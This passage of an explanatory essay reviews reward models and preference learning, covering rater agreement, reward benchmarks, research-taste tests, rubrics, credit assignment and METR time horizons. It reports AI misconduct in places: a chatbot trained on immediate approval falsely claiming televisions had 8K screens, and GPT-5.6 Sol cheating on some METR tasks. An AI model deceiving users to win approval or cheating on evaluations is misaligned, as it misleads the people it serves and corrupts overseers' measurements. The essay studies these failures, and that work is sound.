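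They also tried tasks where judging should be about as hard as producing. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so producing them took almost no planning. Two-stage training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a summary written by a person. A network needs the person's summary to judge by this score, and if it has that summary, it can output the same text. Two-stage training brought no improvement on this task.

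The ROUGE-L test is the more convincing of the two, because another round of direct training raised the score slightly, so improvement was still possible even though two-stage training didn't achieve it. In the two-word summary test, the gap may have closed partly because one such summary can't be much better than another. GPT-4o also both supplied the preferences and judged the results in that test, so it provides little evidence about what people prefer.

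*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found in controlled experiments that using an explicit reward model accounts for a substantial part of the advantage that repeated rounds of training have over training on a fixed set of comparisons.

But a small judge isn't good enough for every subject. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained language models to judge answers. The training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a judge by 10%, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to judge its own answers hardly improved. Using that small model as the reward didn't improve the policy. We would expect this if assessing mathematics takes nearly as much skill as producing it. A small reward model may therefore be enough to teach a pension assistant to write clearly, but not to teach it how to combine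 five pensions.

### How often can a reward model be right?

Raters disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. Two raters chose the same summary 73% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' evaluations, and Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed 72.6% of the time.

Suppose that every pair has a majority view, meaning the choice that most raters would make. Suppose also that each rater matches it independently, with the same probability p on every pair. Two raters then agree if both match the majority view or if neither does:

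p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p ≈ 0.84. Under these assumptions, a reward model can match a single rater's choices at most about 84% of the time, which it would do by always predicting the majority view.

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose judgements they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. So a reward model agreed with a rater from its training data about as often as a second rater would have. The 72.4% is well short of 84%, but it understates how often the model was right. Under the same assumptions, the model gave the majority view about 83% of the time.

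Data from Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough check on the assumptions. When they replaced one rater's choice with the majority choice of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If a researcher behaves like one more independent rater, the calculation gives 78%.

The weakest assumption is that p is the same for every pair. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from the same set of summaries. The 22 raters split evenly on one pair and all made the same choice on another. The best possible predictor of a rater's choice would be right half the time on the first pair and every time on the second.

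If pairs vary like this, the ceiling is lower than 84%. In the most extreme case, raters would be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%. Two raters would still agree 73% of the time, but the best possible predictor would also be right only 73% of the time. So when raters agree 73% of the time, the ceiling is somewhere between 73% and 84%. A reward model that scores 72% might have a lot left to learn or almost nothing, and we can't tell which from the average rate of agreement.

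Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons that differed in how much raters agreed. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement learned slowly. The most accurate model had trained on a mixture of clear and close pairs, and it did better than one trained only on the clearest. Pairs with an obvious winner may teach a network little beyond avoiding obvious faults.

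The ceiling also depends on how people judge. Researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Some of that increase may come from people deferring to a colleague, but it also suggests that much of the disagreement came from details that one person had noticed and another had missed. Discussion would help less where raters disagree because they have different values, as they might about tobacco shares, and it would be a mistake to treat that kind of disagreement as noise.

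### Using demonstrations and comparisons together

Most developers train on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, but the second stage may undo something that only the demonstrations taught. Jeon and colleagues treat all feedback as evidence about one reward, which suggests using both kinds throughout. However, they model a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, which is usually far too many options to compute.

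*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that avoids this problem. It assumes only that a good demonstration is better than anything the policy has done so far or will do later. A failed demonstration, such as a letter that confused a saver, counts as worse than the policy's attempts. LEOPARD trains a single reward model on these rankings and the raters' comparisons, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. As the policy improves, LEOPARD adds the policy's new attempts to the ranking and retrains the reward model.

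Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and walking with a four-legged robot. They gave it half as many comparisons and half as many demonstrations as they had used when testing each kind alone. In all four tasks, it did considerably better than learning a reward from demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons. It also beat an earlier method of combining the two. Part of its advantage may come from a ranking of the demonstrations, which the other methods had no way to use.

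Good demonstrations alone gave the best results in two of the four tasks, demonstrations with comparisons in a third, and a mixture that also included failed demonstrations in the fourth. Demonstrations with comparisons did consistently well, so they seem a reasonable choice when nobody knows in advance which mixture will work best.

These results probably overstate how useful demonstrations from people would be. A program produced all the feedback, and the demonstrations came from a policy trained on the real reward. Human advisers have no such advantage, and their letters on the hardest pension questions may not be very good.

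The assumption that demonstrations are always better is harmless while the assistant writes worse letters than the advisers do, but it could become a problem once the assistant writes better ones. LEOPARD would then train the reward model to score those better letters below the advisers'. Models can reach that point, since Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred the trained models' summaries to the ones people had written. Stiennon and colleagues avoided the problem by including the human-written summaries in the pairs they showed to raters, who were free to prefer the model's.

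## Which judgements of quality do reward models get right?

When a language model is trained to write letters about pensions, a reward model replaces the raters and scores far more letters than they will ever read. Developers can't tell from its average agreement with raters which of its judgements to trust. It might catch a wrong pension figure nine times out of ten but be unable to tell a dull letter from a good one. Training would then make the figures more accurate but wouldn't reliably improve the prose.

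### Scores by kind of judgement

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them real questions that people had asked chatbots. In most categories, each prompt comes with four answers and only one is right, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives the best score in each category among the top-ranked models.

| Kind of judgement | What the reward model has to do | Best score (%) |
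|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | Prefer the answer that responds to the question | 98.4 |
| Safety | Prefer the answer that rightly helps or rightly refuses | 96.9 |
| Equally good answers | Rank every right answer above every wrong one, without a strong favourite among the right ones | 90.6 |
| Mathematics | Prefer the correct solution | 89.8 |
| Factuality | Prefer the answer without invented facts | 87.2 |
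| Precise instructions | Prefer the answer that obeys an exact rule | 66.3 |

These six top scores come from five different models. The score for equally good answers combines accuracy with a measure of how evenly the model rates the correct ones, so the 25% baseline doesn't apply to it.

Some of the differences come from how Malik and colleagues made the wrong answers. For the on-topic category, a language model altered each question slightly to produce answers that missed the point of the original. A reward model can often identify these answers from their subject matter alone. In the factuality category, an answer counted as accurate if two language models independently judged it so, which means a high score partly measures agreement with other models.

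Scores from 2025 are also likely to understate what newer reward models can do. The ranking includes two generations of a reward model from the developer Skywork, both built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Between the two generations, the score rose from 69.9% to 84.6% on factuality, from 62.8% to 77.6% on mathematics and from 42.5% to 66.3% on precise instructions. Since the underlying model was the same, most of the gain must have come from better preference data or better training.

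### Why an exact rule is hard to score

The hardest task for reward models in Malik and colleagues' tests was judging whether an answer obeyed a precise instruction, such as "Answer without the letter u", even though a few lines of code can check this. Malik and colleagues used such programs to label the answers. They put one answer that obeyed the instruction beside three that broke it, then checked by hand that obeying it hadn't made the answer worse in other ways.

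The design explains part of this. In the other categories, a wrong answer usually has other flaws too, so a general sense of quality helps to identify it. Here the three answers that break the rule may be as helpful and well written as the right one, or more so, because avoiding the letter u tends to make prose awkward.

The training data probably explains more. Reward models learn from comparisons in which raters picked the better answer overall, and few raters count words or check for a particular letter. Language models also read tokens instead of letters, so their input doesn't directly show whether a word contains a "u". An ordinary reward model also has to produce a single score without first writing out any reasoning.

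The lack of working is probably not the main problem, because language models that can write out their reasons don't always do better. As judges on precise instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 61.9%, but Claude Opus 4 scored only 41.9%. A judge that can explain its choice may still not check each word.

If savers ask a pension firm for letters of under 200 words, the firm should use a program to count the words rather than expect a reward model to learn the rule from comparisons.

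### From test scores to better answers

Without further training of the policy, a reward model can score several of its answers and pass on the best one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers to the same question. Reward models with higher average scores on RewardBench 2 generally picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

The link was much weaker when they trained policies against 17 of the reward models. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the test produced similarly good policies. The model each reward model was trained from mattered more. When it came from a different family than the policy, the policy often barely improved, even if the reward model ranked near the top. This may be because a reward model judges text best when it resembles what its own family writes. High accuracy on the test therefore helps, but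 developers can't choose a reward model by its score alone.

### When neither text has a mistake

All six categories have a right answer of some kind. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by the ByteDance Seed team and its collaborators, presents WritingPreferenceBench, which tests reward models on judgements that don't have one. It contains 1,800 pairs of texts written by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising. A filter first removed texts with serious errors, then trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair went into the test if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths weren't too far apart.

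Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, and guessing would get 50%. General-purpose language models asked to choose did little better, averaging 53.9%. On functional writing, presumably the genre closest to a pension letter, the ordinary reward models scored between 48.0% and 65.2% in English.

*Beyond Correctness* reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing reach 81.8%, which is one model's score on the English pairs. The other two reasoning models scored 56.8% and 62.5% on those pairs, and the best ordinary reward model scored 62.6%. The paper concludes that judging style may require such reasoning, but reasoning can't fully explain the high score, because two of the three models that used it did no better than the best ordinary one. The general-purpose models that reasoned at length had no advantage either.

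Two reward models, one from Nvidia and one from Skywork, have identical published English results in seven of eight genres and in the average, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out one of the two rows only moves the 52.7% to 53.5%, so the error doesn't change the conclusion much. The paper also gives the best Chinese score as 64.5% in the text and 73.3% in the table.

*Beyond Correctness* stresses how erratic the models were. Nvidia's, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are exact elevenths, so 18.2% probably means two right out of eleven, and swings of that size are unsurprising with so few pairs. Nvidia's model was also designed for judging mathematics, so there is no reason to expect it to judge poetry well.

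The matching for length seems to have been loose too. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if each pair were closely matched. Ordinary reward models evidently gained little from any clue in the length, but it is harder to rule out that the model that scored 81.8% benefited from one.

### When the user states the style

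Perhaps the problem is asking which text is better without saying who it is for. A 25-year-old saver who has never had a pension needs a different letter from a retired accountant, and each might explain their situation when they write in.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can judge which style of answer suits a prompt. They began with 1,097 requests and had language models answer each one in four styles, which differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote a more specific prompt to suit each answer. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt was a request for a precise legal definition and another was a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. The reward model was given one prompt and all four answers, and had to give the highest score to the answer that the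 prompt was written for.

Zhou and Li got the best result, 49.27%, by asking Qwen3-235B, a very large general-purpose model, to rank the four answers. Guessing would again give 25%. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the model's ranking stayed the same only 16% of the time. The best ordinary reward model, with 8 billion parameters, was almost as accurate at 49.16% and kept its ranking 58% of the time. The same small model was right 70% of the time on pairs of answers, which shows how much harder it is to choose among four.

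These scores are well above chance, so reward models do respond to a stated style, but less than a user would want. This may be because most of their training data favours one general idea of a good answer. The 25-year-old saver could ask for something short and simple and still get an answer from a policy shaped by a preference for thorough letters.

We can't tell how bad 49% is without knowing how well people would do, and they might also disagree about which answer suits a prompt. Zhou and Li inspected only a fifth of the data by hand, and they acknowledge that model-written prompts and answers may lack the variety of real ones. Real users seldom describe the style they want as fully as these prompts do, which would make the task harder in practice. But they may also differ in more obvious ways than five adjustable features of style, which could make it easier.

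### Judging research ideas

Researchers often use "research taste" to mean judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It is a good test for reward models because it matters a great deal, and experts acquire it slowly and can't write down the rules. Several groups tried to measure it in 2026, and their results seem to contradict one another.

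In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for research on AI safety and asked ten researchers in the field to mark them. Models then predicted which of two proposals a researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

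The human score of 77% applies to relatively clear cases. When researchers first marked the proposals on their own, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss the proposals in twos and revise their marks, and kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher felt strongly confident about both and had marked them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The score is also simulated, since it often compares marks that two different people gave to the two proposals. Where one other researcher had marked both, agreement was 83%, but that covers only 50 pairs.

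Before the discussion, researchers had 90 minutes to mark 15 proposals individually, or six minutes per proposal. A comment on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion. Some of the early disagreement had mundane causes that discussion could fix, such as misreading a proposal. But after six minutes with a proposal and a discussion of it, researchers still couldn't know whether the experiment would work.

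Fable 5 did much worse on pairs whose proposals answered the same motivating question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. The researchers had instructions not to mark proposals on how well they answered their questions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Fable 5 and the other models seem to have been rewarding proposals for staying on topic, which is what reward models judge best.

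*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured results rather than relying on expert opinion. It used eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing data to train a model on. The model or person being tested proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it on a single chip, and the proposer read the report and suggested the next one. At least two specialists attempted each problem, and models were compared with the best attempt. If the specialist needed 20 hours on the chip to reach a given result and the model needed 10, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of the specialists' attempts.

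*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged models' research proposals by how much they overlapped with later human papers. Zhong and colleagues gave six models the papers published in four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. They used the overlap among human papers as the human level. The proposals reached about 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited.

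*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) introduced SnyderBench, which compares models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Does the skill differ, or the measure?

Several models, including Claude Opus 5, took both *TASTE* and *TasteVal*, the two tests with the most opposed results. Claude Opus 5 did no better than guessing on *TASTE*, but its score of 1.12 on four of the *TasteVal* problems was about level with the best specialists. The same model can't both have research taste and lack it, so the tests must differ in the skill they require, in what they count as success, or in both.

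The skills differ. A model taking *TasteVal* can try something, see the result and try again, while *TASTE* allows a single judgement without feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much the feedback matters by withholding the scores and the data needed to calculate them. Opus 5's score on the same four problems dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. With four problems, this could be chance, and the specialists it was competing with had still had the scores. But an older model's score dropped by a similar proportion, and we would expect this effect if much of the skill lies in using feedback well. Specialists also remained better at recognising when a small improvement was just noise.

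*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of problem, because the test supplied the problems. That fits the SnyderBench result, in which models were good at design and poor at choosing questions. *IdeaTaste* suggests the opposite. Its proposals shared problems with human papers far more often than they shared methods, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is turning a problem into a concrete plan.

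I would put more weight on the measure in that case. It would count a proposal as a failure to match even if its method were better than that of any 2026 paper. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest marks from reviewers who didn't know which texts came from models. Matching what people did is therefore a poor guide to quality, at least when comparing models. Most of the six models were also small or cheap.

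The blind reviews still give some support to Zhong and colleagues' conclusion. Reviewers scored the proposals almost as high as human papers for presentation (58 against 63 out of 100) but much lower for likelihood of success (50 against 71). Nobody ran the experiments, so the success scores are again expert predictions that might have turned out wrong.

Citations are a standard that is easier to obtain, and there are enough of them to train on. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes training a reward model on pairs of papers from the same field and period, with the more cited paper treated as preferred. The reward model is then used to train a policy to propose ideas. But citations also reflect fashion. *TastyBench* found that leading models are bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations, and suggests that this measure is itself flawed.

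Models' lack of skill probably explains part of the gap between them and people on *TASTE*, since human researchers did much better on the same pairs with the same instructions. But no test has yet had models and experts choose between proposals and then carried out the proposals to see who was right. If the experts were right only slightly more often than the models, their choices would be a poor target for a reward model. *rTaste* (2026) also reports that language models asked whether a proposal is sound are strongly biased towards approving it, and a policy could not learn from a reward model that approved all its ideas equally.

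### Writing the criteria down

When raters compare two letters, their reasons get lost. A rubric keeps the reasons as a list of written criteria for a particular request, usually with a weight for each. Suppose a saver asks whether they can afford to retire at 60. An adviser might require the letter to

- give the projected income in today's money (weight 3)
- mention the cost of drawing the pension early (weight 2)
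- answer the question in the first paragraph (weight 1)
- explain any technical terms (weight 1).

A language model marks the letter against each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the letter earns. If the letter omits the cost of drawing the pension early but meets every other criterion, it earns 5 out of 7, or about 0.71. Reinforcement learning then works as it does with a computed reward. The method turns one vague judgement into several narrow ones, which are easier to make and to audit. It also gives partial credit, and a program can take over the marking of any criterion it can check.

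*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025) used this approach for general requests. It made a checklist from each instruction and combined a language model's marks with checks by programs. It was the only method in the comparison to improve results on all five tests, including a gain of six points on one test of following instructions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reported a relative improvement of up to 28% on a test of medical advice, compared with training on a judge's single overall mark. Because that test also grades answers by rubric, as the training did, the advice itself may have improved less than the score.

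Criteria can also help a model judge research. Fable 5 scored 60% on *TASTE* with the researchers' marking guide and about 46% without it. Examples of researchers' past choices improved some models' scores but lowered others'. The models' explanations suggest that they often just identified which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A rubric can only reward what somebody has put into words. In Spangher and colleagues' study, written criteria predicted people's choices only moderately well. Some of what the criteria missed was noise, and some was presumably taste that nobody had articulated. Good criteria also take a lot of expert time to write, as with FrontierCode. Heavy training will also push a policy towards letters that satisfy the rubric's wording but not what its writers intended, such as one that mentions the cost of early retirement in a footnote.

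It's unclear whether experts judge better with criteria than without them. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026) allows a direct comparison, with about 1,500 rubric scores and as many choices between pairs from practising lawyers on the same 30 legal tasks. Criteria should help most where an expert can name the parts of a good answer, which is largely possible for legal and pension advice but much less so for poetry.

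### How far behind are the hard-to-check skills?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that models improve fastest at tasks they can practise, where they can start again, make many attempts and have a program reward each one. They have to learn other skills through whatever carries over from that training, or through weaker methods such as imitation. This would explain why models excel at mathematics and code but lag in creative and strategic work.

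Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, accepts much of this but rejects the common conclusion that models aren't improving at the tasks they do worse on. Todd finds rapid progress almost everywhere, including on a test of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and estimates that hard-to-check skills are only a couple of years behind. On that estimate, four more years at the present rate would produce superhuman ability in many of them. Todd partly excepts research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, which may be improving more slowly.

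Two points support the argument. First, ease of checking is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods should still work with slower or noisier feedback, though training would take longer and cost more. Second, skills learned on tasks that are easy to check carry over to tasks that are harder to check, as they did to some extent in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

The improvement in Skywork's reward models fits Todd's picture, and so does *TasteVal*, where the best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that can be scored quickly and reliably, so this is progress on experimental judgement where the feedback is good. The models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

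Evidence from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is less favourable to Todd. Its researchers asked models to design new tests of AI as part of the work for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

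A count of zero useful designs can hide progress, however. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how 12 models released over three years performed when given the same piece of research to reproduce. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when judged by whether the result was usable, but a finer measure showed steady improvement long before that. The same may be true of METR's test designs, and only repeated testing with graded marks would show it.

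Tasks can also be hard to check for different reasons. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects tasks that are only expensive to check to be automated much sooner than the rest. Todd's first mechanism applies well to these. If a good experiment costs a million dollars, the feedback is scarce but real, and more money buys more of it. The mechanism applies less well to choosing between two poems, or between two research programmes that nobody will fully carry out, because spending more would only collect more opinions.

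The size of the lag matters a lot to forecasts. In the model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), AI outperforms top experts across the board in June 2027 if judgement about what has real value improves as fast as judgement about experiments, and in February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of that rate. Both rates are assumptions, and the measurements needed to choose between them don't exist yet.

Todd is right that nobody has shown that these skills aren't improving, but the estimate of a couple of years is harder to support for the three exceptions. To measure a lag in years, researchers need a test that can score both people and several generations of models. *TasteVal* provides one for experiments. *TASTE* could provide one for research proposals, but its 92 pairs are too few to show whether a model has improved by five points. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many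 pairs, and experts would need to feel confident about each one.

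## Why are preferences about distant consequences hard to learn?

The researchers who marked proposals for *TASTE* couldn't know whether the experiments would work. Similarly, a rater comparing two pension letters can't tell from either one whether the saver will have enough money at 80, which is what the saver mostly wants.

Preferences about distant consequences are hard to learn because the consequences arrive too late to train on. Raters who judge an output today have to predict what it will lead to. When the consequences do arrive, someone still has to work out which of many decisions caused them.

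One difficulty is the delay, because a firm can't wait twenty years for results before training its model. It could use letters from twenty years ago, whose results it knows, but those letters recommend old products under old tax rules.

### One result, a thousand decisions

Suppose the assistant makes about one decision a week for a saver, such as whether to move money between funds. After twenty years it has made roughly 1,000 decisions, and the developer then learns only whether the saver has enough. Working out how much each decision contributed to a result is called credit assignment.

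Imagine that only one of the 1,000 decisions matters. A good choice there gives the saver a 60% chance of having enough, and a bad choice gives 40%. While learning, the assistant makes every decision well or badly at random. After 100 savers have retired, the decision that matters will typically show a gap of about 20 percentage points between good and bad choices, but about 45 of the decisions that don't matter will show a gap that large by luck. After 400 retirements, luck will rarely produce such a gap, so the decision that matters stands out.

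In practice, many decisions probably each have a small effect. If a good choice raises the chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points, it takes about a million retirements before that gap is twice the difference chance alone would typically produce. Training algorithms such as GRPO don't test decisions one at a time, but the same noise affects them.

Discounting reduces the noise by limiting how far back a reward counts. With a discount factor of 0.99, training credits each decision mainly with what happens over the next few hundred steps. But it also nearly removes the distant future from the objective. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its weight (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), so £1 now counts for more than £20,000 then. Raising the factor to 0.999 leaves 37% of the weight but brings back much of the noise.

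The discount factor applies at each step, so the weight on a distant outcome depends on the number of steps before it rather than the number of years. With a factor of 0.99, an outcome twenty years away would keep 9% of its weight if the assistant made one decision a month, and 82% if it made one a year. A developer who changes how often the assistant acts without adjusting the discount factor therefore also changes how much weight the saver's old age gets.

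### What each method does about the wait

Cloning can start immediately because the advisers' letters already exist, but it copies advice before anyone knows how it turned out. The firm could copy only the advisers whose savers ended up well off, but some of those advisers will just have been lucky. On a long task, the clone's own small errors also compound.

Inverse reinforcement learning might infer how much an adviser cares about a saver's old age, but it would have to separate that concern from the adviser's forecasts, which may be wrong.

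Training on a computed reward has to either wait for the final outcome or reward something that happens sooner. For example, the firm could base the reward on the pension's value after one year. The assistant would then learn to increase that value, perhaps by choosing investments that usually do well for a year but occasionally lose nearly everything.

In RLHF, a rater predicts the outcome, so feedback is available immediately. But the prediction depends on what the letter says, so a letter that promises a comfortable retirement can make the rater's forecast more favorable without improving the retirement itself.

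### Showing raters what happened next

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need for raters to predict the consequences of advice. A model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens as a result, and the rater sees this simulation before judging.

In their main experiment, a chatbot had a table of three products, such as televisions, with a price and eight features for each. The shopper couldn't see the table, so they had to ask the chatbot before buying one product or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked something the shopper needed scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost £400 and the shopper paid £500 for another suitable one, the score was 0.8.

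A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and judged the conversations. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses, and used them to train chatbots of 7 and 8 billion parameters. For ordinary RLHF, the judge compared conversations without any information about how the purchases had worked out. For RLHS, it first received some information about the result, such as whether the television had the resolution the shopper wanted.

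When the chatbot was trained with immediate feedback, the shopper's satisfaction rose steadily but the purchase score fell below zero, meaning that on average the shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the shopper wanted an 8K screen and none of the three televisions had one, but the chatbot claimed that two did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said none did. Its satisfaction ratings and purchase scores rose together, and the purchase scores ended above zero. The other two settings showed a similar pattern.

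Liang and colleagues also gave general truthfulness tests to chatbots trained only on shopping. Hindsight training improved the results, while ordinary RLHF made them worse than before training. In an online study, people made better choices and were more satisfied with the hindsight-trained chatbot.

Even an imperfect simulation can have an advantage over asking a rater to guess. If the simulator never reads the chatbot's claims, exaggerating them can't change the simulated outcome, so training on that outcome doesn't reward exaggeration.

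But the simulator can still be wrong. Suppose it assumes that savings grow by 5% a year after inflation, and the true figure turns out to be 3%. After twenty years, £100,000 would become about £265,000 in the simulation but only about £181,000 in reality. Every rater would see savers living comfortably on contributions that were too small, and the assistant would learn to recommend contributing that little. Simulating more savers wouldn't help, because every simulation would use the same growth rate.

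Shopping was also an easy case because the simulator only had to reveal a fact from the table, such as whether a television has an 8K screen, which is already settled when the shopper pays. For a pension, it would have to predict markets, health and changes in the law. The experiments are good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide to results, but much weaker evidence that a model can simulate results twenty years ahead.

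### Do people judge the result or the decision?

When raters compare clips of a robot or a game, the usual reward model adds up a reward for each moment of a clip and assumes that raters tend to prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people pay more attention to how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, which for actions with predictable results is

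regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

V is the most reward that can still be collected from that point on. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret, no matter how much reward it contains.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a driving game. Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose two cars start four moves from the goal. The best route is to drive straight there, for a total of 46 points. A rater watches three moves by each car.

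| What the car does | Points in the clip | Best possible points afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the goal | −3 | 49 | 0 |
| Drives away, collecting a coin on every move | 0 | 43 | 3 |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 95% of raters will prefer the coin collector if they choose by points in the clip, but that 95% will prefer the car heading for the goal if they choose by regret.

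Knox and colleagues collected people's choices between short clips of a grid game and found that regret predicted those choices better than the total reward within each clip. Rewards learned by assuming that people choose by regret also produced policies that served people's goals better. This suggests that people who watch a few seconds of behaviour already take some account of where it is leading, which is encouraging for learning preferences about distant consequences.

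A learner can badly misread people's preferences if it assumes they judge a clip by adding up points for what happens in it. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is still speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the escape. The learner would conclude from that choice alone that people want to scrape walls.

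The mistake isn't always so harmful. As the title suggests, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about a learner that mistakes a measure of decision quality for a reward. In the driving game, such a learner might assign 0 to each move towards the goal and −1 to each coin-collecting move away from it. A policy trained on those numbers would still drive straight to the goal.

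However, comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every move's reward. The learner could instead arrive at +2 and +1, which predict the same choices. Each of those moves would then earn points, so the car would do best by driving around forever. Knox and colleagues proved that adding up points can fail to identify the right reward when routes differ in length. Under the regret model, unlimited comparisons identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

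Judging by regret requires the rater to recognise a good decision, and Knox and colleagues accept that raters with little expertise are less likely to do so. In the driving game, anyone can see which way the goal is. To judge a pension letter by regret, a rater would need to know which plan is best for the next twenty years, and so would again have to forecast the consequences.

People may also judge a decision by a result that came from luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins is a bad decision with a good result, and Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge it by either the decision or the result, depending on how the researcher asks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could bring raters' judgments closer to whichever rule the learning algorithm assumes, without changing what the raters want.

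Showing raters the relevant totals worked well, but computing those totals requires knowing the true reward, which RLHF is trying to learn. Training raters to apply a rule also worked well in the game where they learned it, but in a new game they didn't follow one of the rules at all, possibly because the task was too tiring. Rewording the question is the easiest of the three methods, but it had a clear effect only for some rules in some settings.

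The choice of rule doesn't affect most language model training much yet, because raters compare single answers, and for these the rules give nearly the same prediction. It would matter more for an assistant that corresponded with a saver for years.

### Agents that finish long tasks

AI agents can do a day's programming, so long chains of decisions are possible to learn. METR measures this ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

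The time horizons of later models are harder to measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR considers the suite's estimates above 16 hours unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, about 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes.

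METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, the original chart had shown the time horizon doubling every four months. The trend seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% regardless of how the analysis treated uncertainty about human completion times, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

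So agents can learn to make long sequences of decisions when the result comes only at the end. But an agent can typically get feedback on a twelve-hour task in much less than twelve hours. The figure measures how long a person would need, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. A program can then score the result immediately. The horizon that matters for training is the delay before feedback, which is very short for even METR's longest tasks compared with a pension.

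### Length, or the cost of a trial?

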